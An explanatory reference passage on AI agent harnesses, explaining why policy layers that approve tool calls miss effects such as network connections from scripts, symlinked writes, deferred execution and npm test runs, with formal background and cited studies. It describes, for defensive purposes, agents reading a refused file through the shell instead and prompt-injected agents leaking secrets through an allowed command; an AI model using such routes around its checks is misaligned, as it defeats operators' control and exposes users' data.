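# When an AI agent's permitted action has effects its policy layer does not represent

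## How a policy layer decides what an agent may do

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a person by reading and editing files, running commands and calling online services. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, passes the model's proposed actions to the tools that perform them and returns the results. Models make mistakes, and the text an agent reads (a web page, a comment in some code) may contain instructions from a stranger, so many harnesses include a policy layer that allows each proposed action, refuses it, or refers it to a person. The policy layer bases its decision on a short description of the action, which may leave out some of the action's effects.

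Suppose an agent has to summarise a spreadsheet, and its operator has forbidden network access. The policy layer enforces the ban by searching the command line, the text that starts a program, for the names of programs that send or fetch data. The agent proposes to run a Python script. The command line contains only the names of the Python interpreter and the script, and neither is on the forbidden list, so the policy layer allows the command. The script then opens a network connection, perhaps because a library it loads checks for updates. No attack was involved, and the policy layer worked as its programmers intended.

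### From the model's proposal to the operating system

The model's part ends with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. In the example, the tool runs shell commands and the argument is the command line. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) defines the harness as the infrastructure between model output and external action, and separates it from the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts. The script's connection happens in the environment, outside the harness that contains the policy layer.

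Once the policy layer allows the call, the harness passes the command line to a shell, a program that interprets typed commands. The shell fills in any variables and abbreviations, finds the program and starts it. A running program is called a process. It has its own memory, normally inherits its permissions from whatever started it, and can start further processes that inherit those permissions. Here the process is the Python interpreter, which loads the script and the libraries it imports. To open a file or a connection, the process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes the system call as the only legal interface to the kernel, with a fixed form and documented side effects. It says agent tools fall short of this standard because their meaning depends on natural language and their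 side effects are undeclared.

Different facts are present at each stage of this route.

| Stage | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model's context | The user's request; what the agent has read and written so far | What the script will really do on this computer |
| Tool call | Tool name and command line | The user's request; the script's code |
| Shell | Command line with variables filled in; working directory | The user's request; the script's code |
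| Process | The script's code, libraries and data | The user's request |
| System call | The operation, and the file or network address | The user's request; the tool call that led here |

As a request is translated into lower-level operations, information about its purpose is lost, and information about its effects appears only near the lowest level. When the policy layer decides whether to allow a script, the address the script will contact may be in the script's file or in one of its libraries. It may not exist yet if the script computes it from data it hasn't read.

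A designer can put a check at more than one of these stages. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares two places for one. A guard examines the tool name and arguments before the harness dispatches the call, and a sandbox enforces limits when the running tool tries to reach a file or the network. For a file read, the guard can check the path as the model wrote it, while the sandbox can check the path it resolves to. For a message to an online service, the guard can check the service's name and the whole message body, but the sandbox can check only the network destination. For a shell command, the guard can check the command string, and the sandbox enforces its file and network limits whatever the string contains.

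Neither place gives a designer everything. Singh and Srinivasa qualify their own list by noting that a policy may not check every available field. In their system, the guard received the body of each outgoing message, but its rule examined only the destination. A better rule could fix that, but no rule over the command line could have fixed the case of the Python script, because the address was never in the command line.

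*AgentBouncer* (2026) puts the check at the lowest stage. It intercepts a tool's system calls before the kernel acts on them, so a denied operation never takes effect. A system call alone does not show why it was made, so a language model uses the task and the tool call behind it to assess whether the access is necessary and safe. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) enforce rules in the kernel and address the same problem by letting the agent write some of them. They argue that the agent has read the project and can work out which command "run the tests" refers to. Rules from a higher authority, such as the user, load before the agent starts, and the agent cannot weaken them.

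### The decision as a function

Most policy layers sit higher up, at the tool call, and their decisions have a common form. The tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy go in, and one of three answers comes out. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, a description of a harness from August 2026, write this as

D : T × A × Σ × P → {allow, prompt, deny}

where T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ the state of the running agent and P the policy; "prompt" means that the harness asks a person. Each rule in the policy has four parts: a condition on the tool's name, a condition on the arguments, a condition on the state, and the answer to give. A rule applies to a call when all three conditions hold.

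The Agentao harness checks each action in a fixed order. It first refuses a small class of actions outright. If the agent is in read-only mode, it then refuses every tool not marked read-only. Next it applies prohibitions for the particular run, then the rules of the host application (the program that contains the agent), then those of the chosen mode. The first host or mode rule that applies decides the outcome. If no rule applies, Agentao asks the user about any tool whose description marks it for confirmation and runs any other tool.

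That last step involves the distinction between a denylist, which names the actions to refuse and allows the rest, and an allowlist, which names the actions to allow and refuses the rest. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argued for basing access on permission rather than exclusion because of how each approach fails. A mistake in an allowlist tends to block a legitimate action, which someone soon notices, while a mistake in a denylist tends to let through an action that should have been refused, which nobody notices in normal use. Agentao cautiously refuses malformed calls and unknown tools, but it allows a registered tool that no rule mentions and that isn't marked for confirmation.

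The network ban in the example was a denylist. An allowlist would have done better only if it left out Python, which would greatly limit a coding agent. An operator who wants the agent to be useful will put Python on the list, and that entry in effect permits whatever any Python script does.

Agentao describes a case close to this one. An agent answers questions about a local dataset by writing an analysis or plotting script into its workspace and running it through the shell. The host can allow ordinary analytical commands while requiring confirmation for broader ones. The script's text passes through the policy layer only once, as an argument to the file-writing tool, before the script runs. When the agent runs the script, the argument is just a file name. The form of the rules would let a host store the earlier text in the state Σ and write a condition on it, but the published procedure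 names only one item of state, the mode.

A tool's description matches its effect much more closely when the tool is narrow. In another of the paper's cases, the agent handles support tickets, and one tool sends a reply to the customer. Calling that tool is nearly the same as sending the message, so a rule about the call also governs the effect. The description can still mislead, because the example policy allows sending when a "confidence" argument is at least 0.9, and the model supplies that argument itself. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that tool descriptions in general may be incomplete, out of date or manipulated, and that third-party extensions may have side effects outside the harness's control. They do not report how often Agentao's decisions are right.

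A second design, from September 2026, makes the description explicit. In Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, the policy never receives the tool call itself. A function α first reduces the call to a record with a fixed set of fields:

r = α(τ, perm, H, c)

Here τ is the user's task, perm the permissions that come with it, H the history so far and c the proposed call. The record's fields include whether the action sends something out, whether the task permits the tool, where an argument came from, and whether an approval is still outstanding. The system computes some fields directly from structured data, a language model chooses the values of others from a short list, and the rest are logical combinations of these two kinds. A function V then takes the record and the policy and returns allow or deny.

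Fixed records let the operator prove, before deployment, that a policy meets a stated safety condition. A solver searches all possible records for one on which the policy would breach the condition, and the operator deploys the policy only if the solver finds none. The proof covers only what the records represent. If α gives two calls the same record, V gives both the same verdict, whatever the calls go on to do. If a script makes an outbound connection but the record for "run this script" has the outbound field set to "no", the script will still connect, even if the solver has shown that no forbidden outbound action can pass.

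In ActGov's own tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark that plants material in the agent's inputs to divert it, attacks succeeded in 3.6 to 11.1 per cent of attempts without a defence, depending on the model, and in at most 0.7 per cent with ActGov. With one of the four models, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ActGov also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 76.7 to 60.0 per cent. These figures measure whether planted text can make the agent achieve an attacker's goal through its tools, not whether a permitted call has effects missing from its record. Zhang and colleagues set that second question aside by assuming in their threat model that no action produces an external effect without first passing their check.

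### The reference monitor and complete mediation

In computer security, a mechanism that would make the assumption true is called a reference monitor. Anderson's panel proposed it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report to the United States Air Force on how users with different security clearances could share one computer when some of them might be hostile and could write their own programs. The monitor compares "all references by any program to any program, data or device" with a list of authorised ones. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, program or device, and the permitted operations in the cells.

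Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. He then showed that a commercial system of the time did not meet these requirements. On the HIS 635 computer, hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output. GCOS III did most of its work with that confinement suspended, so the check did not cover every reference. GCOS III could not itself qualify as the checking mechanism, because it and its supporting software ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify.

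A policy layer that checks command lines examines the call, and then a shell and an interpreter carry it out without the policy layer's involvement. Counting the interpreter and the script as parts of the enforcement mechanism makes the problem worse, because the mechanism is then very large and the agent can rewrite part of it.

Saltzer and Schroeder made the second of these requirements a design principle, complete mediation, which requires every access to every object to be checked for authority. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering earlier results, because the authority may have changed since. Agents have a related problem. When a user tells the harness to always allow a certain command, the approval is tied to the command's text, so it still applies after the script that the command runs has changed.

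Whether a policy layer achieves complete mediation depends on what counts as an access. Agentao comes close if only tool calls count, because its design requires records of the decision, the start and the end, in that order, for every executed call. For the Python script, those records would read "allowed", "started" and "completed". The log would not include the one file or network access that mattered, so mediation is incomplete if such accesses count.

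### Why checking every tool call does not check every effect

Operators mostly care about files and addresses. Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 policies in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for agents. Language models sorted the policies, and human reviewers reviewed a sample of the sorting. They classed 83 per cent as rules about something observable in the system, such as a command, a connection or the contents of a file. About one in six of all the policies also needed a record of earlier events, as does the rule that data from a file of secrets must not reach the network.

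A tool call is a poor unit for enforcing such rules, because a single call may run a script, the script may start other programs, and each of those may touch many files. ActPlane gives the example of an agent that must run tests before committing code (recording a change in the project's history). If the agent runs a script it wrote earlier that contains the commit, a check on tool calls detects only that a script is being run. The commit is then part of the modelling gap, the set of effects that an action has but its description lacks, even though the rule is not at fault.

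An agent can also produce the same effect with a different tool. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents misusing files, describes agents that were refused a file by the built-in file reader and then read it through the shell. Harness failures were among the causes in 218 of the reports, and 52 involved a filter that inspected the command string rather than the command's effect. Because the study covers only reports of misuse, it cannot show how often filters work. *Metis* (2026) concludes that, since different paths can lead to the same effect, a gate must report which of them it covers.

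*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) goes further by making coverage a condition of its security claim. It lists the families of side effects (files, processes, network, code repositories, delegation to other agents, package installation) and sets out checks for ways around the gate in each. The claim does not apply to any route that a deployment leaves outside the gate. This seems sounder than assuming coverage, but the operator still has to find every route.

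Moving the check down to system calls closes many of these gaps, but not all. ActPlane's enforcement covers the agent's process and all its descendants, including those that scripts start. According to the ActPlane paper, a home-made program that does the work of Git, the standard tool for commits, would escape a rule that matches Git by name, although the program's file writes and connections would remain visible. Background services, which start earlier and wait for requests from other programs, are harder to cover. When the agent's script sends a request to such a service, the service carries it out with its own permissions. Because the service does not descend from the agent's process, a monitor that follows only the agent's processes records the request but not what the service then does.

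## What counts as a modelling gap

The script that contacts a server to check for updates and the background service that carries out a script's request are both cases where a command has an effect that the policy layer did not connect with it. Several other failures look similar from outside but need different repairs, so a precise definition is useful. The notation below is this reference's own.

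Let c be a command and s the state of the computer when c runs: its files, settings, running programs and network connections. E(c,s) is the set of effects that c has in that state. M(c) is the set of effects that the policy layer attributes to c. The modelling gap is

G(c,s) = E(c,s) \ M(c)

which means every effect in E(c,s) that is missing from M(c). The model M is sound if G(c,s) is empty for every command and every state.

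Few policy layers state M explicitly, but it can be inferred from their rules. For a denylist of network programs, M assigns a network connection to every program on the list and to no others. M does not depend on s because a policy layer usually decides almost entirely from the command. Some policy layers also use part of the state, such as the agent's mode, and M then depends on that part too.

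M(c) may also contain effects that c does not have. This excess, M(c) \ E(c,s), does not affect soundness, but it can make the policy layer refuse harmless commands.

### A write to one file

Suppose an agent asks to write "done" to status.txt in a folder of notes, and the policy layer attributes one effect to the command, a change to that file. The command's actual effects depend on the computer.

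| State of the computer | E(c,s) | Gap | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| status.txt is an ordinary file | Change to status.txt | None | None |
| A service copies the notes folder to a server | Change to status.txt; upload | Upload | None |
| status.txt is a link to a settings file | Change to the settings file | Change to the settings file | Change to status.txt |
| The disk is full | None | None | Change to status.txt |

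The command is the same in every row. Two of the rows have a gap, so M is unsound, even if nearly every computer is like the first row. For the same reason, no number of successful tests on one machine can show that a model is sound. Adding "upload" to M(c) would close the gap in the second row and add to the excess in the other three.

The table omits many effects. For example, writing a file also changes its modification time, uses disk space and slightly warms the processor. If E included all such effects, every usable model would be unsound, and the term "unsound" would be useless. We therefore have to fix the vocabulary of E first, based on what the operator wants to protect, which is usually the contents of files and the places data can go. Even then, a gap matters to a particular policy only if adding the missing effect to M(c) would have changed the decision. The missing upload is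 a gap whatever the policy, but it matters only if the operator has banned network access.

### Three sources of the gap

Sometimes the policy language cannot represent the effect. ActGov's records, for instance, have a fixed set of fields, and an effect that fits none of them cannot appear in M(c), however carefully the system fills in the rest. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes policy layers that miss side effects "unmodeled by the policy language", such as a network call inside a Python script. Sistla and colleagues' own system has a vocabulary of eleven actions, such as reading, copying, uploading and gaining administrator privileges. None describes what a database query does to the data, so the system cannot follow a secret from one table to another. An operator who knows about the omission can refuse all database connections, and Sistla and colleagues tested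 such a policy.

In other cases the policy language can express the effect, but the model does not attach it to the command in question. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, describes a coding agent whose harness asked a person before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown addresses. The policy clearly represented sending data, but it let one common diagnostic command run without asking, although that command contacts an outside server as part of its ordinary work. Secrets left the developer's machine through that command. The paper attributes the leak to excessive privileges and uncontrolled flow of information. It does not list incomplete mediation among the causes, which seems right, since the harness did check the command but wrongly allowed it.

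Experienced programmers make such omissions too. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) recounts the mistakes that he and others made while building Janus, which checked the system calls of untrusted programs. One lesson was that a program with no permission to open files can still create one by crashing, because the operating system may save a copy of the program's memory to disk.

The effect may also come later, through another program. For example, an agent writes a file into a project, and an editor extension runs the file after the agent's command has ended. The policy language may have a term for running a program, and the model may apply it correctly to every command that runs one directly, but the model still has no basis for applying that term to a write.

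### Why the definition needs other programs and a time horizon

To capture deferred effects, E has to include the actions of other programs and extend beyond the end of the command. If E counted only what the agent's own process did before it finished, the editor example would contain no gap. The command wrote a file, as the policy layer expected, so the model would count as sound even though the agent's code had run outside the sandbox.

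Let E_h(c,s) be the effects that any program produces within a time h after c starts and that would not have occurred without c. The second condition excludes what other programs would have done anyway. For example, if the agent writes a new file and a nightly backup copies it, the file's presence in the backup is an effect of the write, but the backup itself is not.

If h ends with the command, E_h excludes deferred effects by definition. With no limit on h, E_h includes everything anyone ever does with the agent's work, such as a manager's decision next month to publish the report it wrote. Planning researchers faced the same question when they asked which consequences belong to an action and which are separate, later events. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, suggests informally that a single step should cover what happens until someone can intervene.

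For a policy layer, the natural horizon is the next check that could stop the effect. If an agent writes a script and then asks to run it, the policy layer makes a second decision, so the effects of running the script belong to the second command, although that check may cover only the script's name. If an editor extension runs the script automatically, there is no second check, and the effects belong to the write. The horizon therefore depends on which host components are present, so s has to include them. It may also depend on whether someone happens to open the project. A cautious definition puts an effect in E_h if any ordinary continuation would produce it.

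### Failures of other kinds

One can distinguish a modelling gap from a badly chosen rule by asking whether the decision would have changed if M(c) had been exactly right. Suppose a policy permits uploads to any address, and the agent uploads a customer list to a stranger. The policy layer correctly modelled the command as an upload, so a better model would have changed nothing, and the operator needs a better rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the broader point that enforcing a policy does not establish that it expresses what its users intended, and treats checking this as an open research problem.

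That test does not separate a modelling gap from a sandbox escape through a software flaw, because an exact model would have included the escape too. In a modelling gap, every component, including the shell, the interpreter and the service, behaves as documented, and the fault is in the policy layer's model. In an escape, the sandbox or the kernel fails to enforce a limit it was designed to enforce. E is therefore best defined for a computer whose kernel and sandbox work as specified. Zheng and colleagues similarly exclude a compromised kernel from ActPlane's guarantees, and Sistla and colleagues exclude kernel exploits and sandbox escapes.

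A modelling gap and prompt injection can occur together or separately. Prompt injection, in which text from a stranger leads the agent to act against its user's wishes, explains why an agent proposed a command. The gap concerns what the command does once the policy layer has allowed it. The diagnostic command involved both, since instructions hidden in a code file had led the agent to use it. The library that checks for updates has a gap but involves no attacker. There is no gap when a web page tricks an agent into sending an email through a tool that the policy layer describes perfectly.

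Harmful content in a permitted file is harder to classify. Suppose an agent with permission to edit a payment program adds a line that rounds every charge upwards. The policy layer correctly represents this as a change to that file. Sistla and colleagues call such cases semantic attacks and hold that no formal runtime monitor can prevent them, because they break no rule about where data flows. By the definition above, there is no gap if the policy refers only to which file changed. But operators often care about contents, and 38 per cent of the project policies that Zheng and colleagues collected required looking inside a file. Under such a policy, a model that records only the path has a gap because it does not represent the contents. Once another program runs the altered code, the effects of that run may also be deferred effects of the write.

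### Three borderline cases

A link is a file system entry that stands for another path. When an agent writes to a link, the policy layer may judge the path in the request while the operating system changes the file at the other end. In this kind of modelling gap, the policy layer can represent the effect but infers it wrongly. Recorded flaws in agent products have taken this form. The Janus programmers tried resolving paths in the monitor, outside the kernel, before judging them, but Garfinkel admits they got it wrong. One difficulty is that the same path can lead to different places for different processes. They later had the kernel resolve each path on behalf of the process that requested it. A monitor can also refuse links altogether, but one option for doing so checks only the last part of a path, according to lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. A newer system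 call can also refuse links earlier in the path.

In the second case, an agent searches every file on the disk for a word, and the search program opens a password file, finds no match and moves on. If the operator's rule is that no process may open the password file, a policy layer that represented the action only as "search for a word" had a gap. If the rule is that passwords must not reach the agent, the case for a gap is weaker, because the program printed nothing from the file and the agent learned only that the word isn't in it. Tether monitors system calls, which show that the program read the file but not whether it used what it read, so it treats the secret as having reached the agent. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether wrongly blocked in testing, 17 involved reads of this sort, and Sistla and colleagues regard the problem as a fundamental limitation of monitoring by system calls.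 The same search can thus produce a gap in one system and an overestimate of the effects in another.

In the third case, the policy layer reads a script, finds nothing objectionable and allows it, but another program changes the script before it runs. The model was correct when the policy layer checked the script, but soundness requires it to be correct for the state in which the command runs, so this is also a modelling gap. Better script analysis cannot remove it. Security engineers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Garfinkel traces the error in Janus to the monitor granting permission in one step and the kernel giving access in another. The lecture notes from MIT CSAIL therefore recommend building the check into the kernel's own handling of the operation.

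A monitor's stored picture of the computer can also go stale without a race condition. Janus used to record the type of each network socket (a program's endpoint for communication) when the program created it. It did not account for an operation that could change what the record referred to, so it could let a program attach a socket to a local network address even though the policy banned this for sockets of that type. The mistake survived for several years, until a rewrite, although a number of other people had read the code. Garfinkel advises developers to query the kernel for its current state and store as little of that state as possible.

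### The frame and ramification problems

AI researchers met a related difficulty in the 1960s, when they tried to describe actions in logic so that a machine could plan. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden. The rules imply that it is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. One could add statements that moving leaves colour unchanged and that painting leaves position unchanged. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N statements, so 50 actions and 200 properties would need nearly 10,000. The frame problem is how to avoid writing all these statements.

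The usual answer is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Logicians call this default the common sense law of inertia. Policy layers rely on it when they treat M(c) as everything a command does. The default works well when the list of effects is complete. The encyclopedia also describes a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard and updates the cup's location in its database. If there was a spoon in the cup, the database now has the wrong location for the spoon.

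The ramification problem concerns indirect effects like the spoon's. Thielscher uses an electric circuit in which a light is on exactly when two switches are closed. Toggling the first switch directly changes only that switch, and whether the light comes on depends on the second. A designer could write a separate rule for each combination of switch positions, but if one switch belongs to n such circuits, each with its own second switch and light, toggling it takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules, or 2,048 for ten circuits. In the worst case, adding one dependency also means rewriting every rule.

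Stating the dependency as a logical fact does not solve the problem either. From "the light is on exactly when both switches are closed", a machine that has just closed the first switch can conclude either that the light came on or that the second switch sprang open. Thielscher therefore adds a direction, using rules of the form "a causes b if condition". The machine first computes an action's direct effects, then applies these rules one after another until the result is consistent.

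In the file example, the single rule "a change in the notes folder causes an upload if the copying service is running" covers every command that writes to the folder. Without it, installing the service would silently make the entries for all those commands wrong.

The encyclopedia considers the technical frame problem more or less solved, but the solutions are of limited help in writing a policy layer because they show how to reason from dependencies that somebody has already stated. Thielscher's method can generate its causal rules automatically, but only from the domain's constraints and a list of what may influence what. On a working computer, every installed program adds dependencies, and most of them exist only in its code. The policy layer's situation seems closer to the wider question that philosophers drew from the frame problem, which is how a robot could ever determine that it had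 revised all the beliefs its action affected.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor questioned the default assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on, so flicking one switch changes an astronomical number of things. Whether the assumption holds depends on which descriptions one admits. E therefore also needs a fixed vocabulary before anyone can say how large a gap is.

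### What a monitor of a single run can enforce

Suppose now that a monitor observes every step a program takes and can stop it at any point. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies such a monitor could enforce, even in principle. He treats a policy as a condition P on the set Π of all runs that a program might have. A monitor sees one run σ at a time, up to the present moment, which places three requirements on any policy it enforces:

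1. P(Π) holds exactly when some test P̂ holds for each run σ in Π separately.
2. If P̂ fails for a finite run, it fails for every continuation of that run.
3. If P̂ fails for a run, it already fails for some finite beginning of it.

Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which say that some definite bad thing never happens. Access control qualifies, because the bad thing is an attempt at a forbidden operation. A guarantee that a user will eventually get a resource does not, since the resource might always arrive in the next step. (A monitor that can also insert or suppress steps can enforce somewhat more.)

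Restrictions on information flow fail the first requirement. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and the monitor never observes those other runs. For example, the agent learns something from the empty search result only because a different password file would have produced a different result. According to Schneider, monitors said to prevent such flows actually enforce a stronger policy that implies their absence, and a stronger policy may also forbid harmless runs.

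Schneider's best-known example is a monitor for the rule "no sending after reading a file". It starts in one state, moves to a second when the program reads a file, and stops the program if it then tries to send. He warns that the monitor captures the rule only if "Send" covers every way of sending, some of which may be deep in the system. A monitor with correct logic but an incomplete definition of "Send" has the second kind of modelling gap discussed above, in which the policy has a word for the effect but lacks the inference from the action to that effect.

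He also assumes that the monitor can stop the program it watches. Some safety properties are unenforceable because the monitor lacks this control. His example is a limit in seconds on how long a user may wait, since no monitor can stop time from passing. Deferred effects pose a similar problem when they run through a service that the agent's monitor cannot halt. The monitor can still forbid the write that would trigger the service, if its policy accounts for the connection.

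### Why exact prediction is impossible

A designer cannot always avoid this problem by analysing programs before they run, because no method can compute E(c,s) exactly for every program. Suppose a predictor could always tell whether a program will ever open a network connection. For any program p, we could build a second program q that runs p with p's network access disabled and opens a connection if p finishes. The predictor's answer about q would then show whether p finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program finishes, so the predictor cannot exist.

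Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the argument beyond networks to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a version for programs that act while they run, whether or not they ever finish. It also finds that a procedure can eventually identify each harmful program by running it until it does the harmful thing, but that no procedure can eventually identify every safe one, because a program that has done no harm so far may still do harm later. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about gatekeepers for AI agents.

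These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they do not rule out methods that work on most of the short scripts agents write. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* also notes that one can decide whether a program performs an action within a given number of steps by running it for that many steps. Running the program produces its effects, so the trial has to take place somewhere that keeps them from becoming permanent, and in a state close enough to the real one.

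*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) states that for a property such as "this agent only accesses approved APIs" (interfaces to other programs), no analysis of arbitrary programs can be sound, complete and decidable at once. A sound analysis misses no violations, a complete one raises no false alarms, and a decidable one always reaches an answer. A designer has to give up one of these. Giving up soundness leaves a modelling gap. Giving up decidability doesn't help, because an analysis that may never answer is useless to a waiting agent, and refusing whenever a time limit expires produces false alarms. The remaining option is to give up completeness and accept false alarms from the start.

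### The price of over-approximation

An over-approximation is a model whose M(c) contains every effect that c could have in any state. It is sound by construction, and the easiest one to build attributes every possible effect to every command. Under that model, a policy that forbids any effect blocks every command, so the difficulty is in keeping the excess small. Tether, for example, assumes that whatever a process writes may derive from any file it has read. This assumption adds far fewer effects than the easiest model does, but it is still often wrong.

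Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than true ones when real violations are rare, as Sistla and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 commands would break the policy, and that a sound check stops all 10 along with 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It then refuses about 510 commands, of which about 500 are harmless. If the policy layer refers these commands to a person instead, approval will be correct about 98 times in 100, and the habit of approving will leave that person poorly prepared to refuse the other two.

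Over-approximation is also safe only for rules that forbid an effect. Many projects have rules that require one, such as running the tests before committing code. If M(c) includes running the tests when the command only might have run them, the policy layer can allow a commit without the required tests. For these rules it is safer to under-approximate, so M(c) should contain only the effects the command is certain to have had. A policy with both kinds of rule therefore needs two models of the same command, one listing the effects it may have and the other listing the effects it must have.

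## Commands that do more than their text says

A coding agent may run a project's tests many times in one session, each time with the same one- or two-word command. The effects can differ between runs because they also depend on how the shell expands the line, on the program's options and settings, and on the other programs it starts. All of this happens while the permitted command is running.

### How the shell rewrites a command

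Before starting a program, the shell replaces parts of the command line. It replaces each variable with its current value and a pattern such as `*.txt` with the names of matching files. If the line contains another command inside `$(...)`, the shell runs that command and inserts its output. The program receives the resulting arguments, so a command to count the lines in `*.txt` may read three files in one folder and three hundred in another. A policy layer that compares its rules with the original line checks it before the shell makes any of these replacements.

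A command's effect can change completely when a variable in it is empty. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking shell scripts before they run, discusses the updater for the Linux version of Steam, a games platform. The updater worked out which folder held Steam, stored the folder's path in a variable, and deleted everything in that folder. In some circumstances the first step failed and left the variable empty. The same deletion command then started from the top of the file system, and several users lost every file they had permission to change.

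Checking a script's text more closely helps only a little. ShellCheck, a program that searches scripts for risky patterns, warns about the updater. Lazarek and colleagues wrote two attempted repairs that differ by one character. The first prevents the script from deleting from the top of the file system, and the second lets it delete only from there. ShellCheck did not identify the first as safe or the second as certain to go wrong. A third repair failed because one lower-case letter made a filter block all text, which left another variable empty. A policy layer that matches command lines against patterns makes the same kind of surface comparison.

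An analyser that followed the script's logic would do better, but it would have many paths to consider. Each command changes the state in which the next one runs. A command to change folder can succeed or fail, so the analyser has to consider both outcomes. Ten such steps in a row give up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths. Lazarek and colleagues point out that the programs a script runs are also opaque. Different developers wrote them in different languages, and many come without readable source code and behave differently across systems.

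A command's options multiply the cases further. To learn what a deletion program does, Lazarek and colleagues propose running it with every valid combination of options on different kinds of target. Two options that can each be on or off give four combinations, and the target may be a file, a folder or missing, which makes 12 trials. With n such options there are 3 × 2ⁿ trials, or more than three million for a program with 20. Most combinations probably have no unexpected effects, but someone has to find the ones that do. Lazarek and colleagues are still optimistic about analyzing scripts before they run, provided that a monitor watches the parts the analysis cannot settle. They propose such a system and work through short examples, but do not measure its performance on real scripts.

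### Options, settings and other programs

A program's name usually suggests one function, but its options may add others. The standard file-search program, `find`, can also delete the files it finds. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a built-in set of commands that it treats as read-only and runs without asking, and `find` is one of them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code still asks the user if a `find` command contains an option that deletes files. It also asks if the command contains an unquoted file pattern, because the shell might expand the pattern into text that `find` interprets as such an option. The policy layer would then have checked a command line that didn't contain the dangerous option.

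A program's behavior can also depend on environment variables, which are named values that a process normally inherits from whatever started it. The PATH variable lists the folders where the shell looks for programs, so changing it can make a familiar command run a different program. Claude Code asks before running any command that sets PATH, even if the rest of the command only reads data.

*CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, an entry in the United States government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw of this kind in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. When the agent was set to run allowlisted commands automatically, some unlisted shell built-in commands also ran without approval. They could change variables that influenced the allowlisted commands. Cursor's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.3. Before then, an operator who reviewed the allowlist would have found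 nothing wrong with its entries, because the flaw was that unlisted commands could run before them.

Configuration files can also change what a command does, and they last longer. Git, for example, reads settings from both the project and the user's account, and it can run hooks, which are scripts that start automatically at certain points. A Git command may therefore start programs that its text does not mention.

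A rule about files might not apply to the programs that a command starts. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule against reading a file does not stop a Python or Node script from opening that file.

### Running the project's tests

Suppose an agent working on a JavaScript project proposes the command `npm test`. npm is a program that installs JavaScript packages and runs a project's routine tasks. Anthropic's documentation uses this command to illustrate Claude Code's approval prompt, which shows the description "Run the test suite", the command, and several possible answers. If the user chooses the answer that stops Claude Code from asking again about `npm test`, whatever arguments follow it, Claude Code saves a rule. The rule also applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository (the project's files and their recorded history).

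A policy layer of this type has the following information about the run:

- the tool, which is the shell
- the command line, `npm test`
- the model's description of the command
- the working directory and the agent's current mode
- the rule that applied, and the resulting answer.

After the policy layer allows `npm test`, npm reads the "test" entry in the project's package file and passes its text to a new shell as a second command line, which the policy layer never received. The shell expands this line and typically starts a test runner, which finds and executes the test files. The runner reads its own settings and loads any plug-ins they name. The tests then call the project's code, so the run can do almost anything that code can do.

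Each effect may be missing from the policy language, missing from the model of this command, or deferred. Which of these applies depends on what the language contains. Suppose it has terms for reading a file, writing a file, starting a program and contacting a network address.

| Effect of the run | Source of the gap |
|---|---|
| The runner loads its configuration, including a file of database passwords | The language can express a file read, but the model does not attach one to `npm test` |
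| The runner imports a plug-in, whose code runs inside the runner's process | The language has no term for loading code into a running program |
| A test starts a browser or a local server | The language can express a program start, but the model does not attach one to `npm test` |
| The runner writes a cache and a report | The language can express a file write, but the model does not attach one to `npm test` |
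| A test connects to an outside service | The language can express a connection, but the model does not attach one to `npm test` |
| A test deletes records from a database | The language has no term for changes inside a database |
| An editor extension later runs a file that a test wrote | The effect is deferred and occurs through another program |

In this example, a richer vocabulary would fix only two of the seven rows. For four others, the operator already has the words but can't tell which of them apply to this project today. If the policy over-approximated by attaching all four to `npm test`, a network ban would block every test run, even in projects whose tests never contact another machine.

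A lasting approval also stays in force when the code that the command runs changes. Coding agents routinely write tests and then run them, so permanently approving `npm test` covers code that the agent has not yet written. Anthropic explains that Claude Code offers lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. For `npm test`, the prompt can show every command line that would be allowed, but not what those commands will do.

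### A Git command that looked read-only

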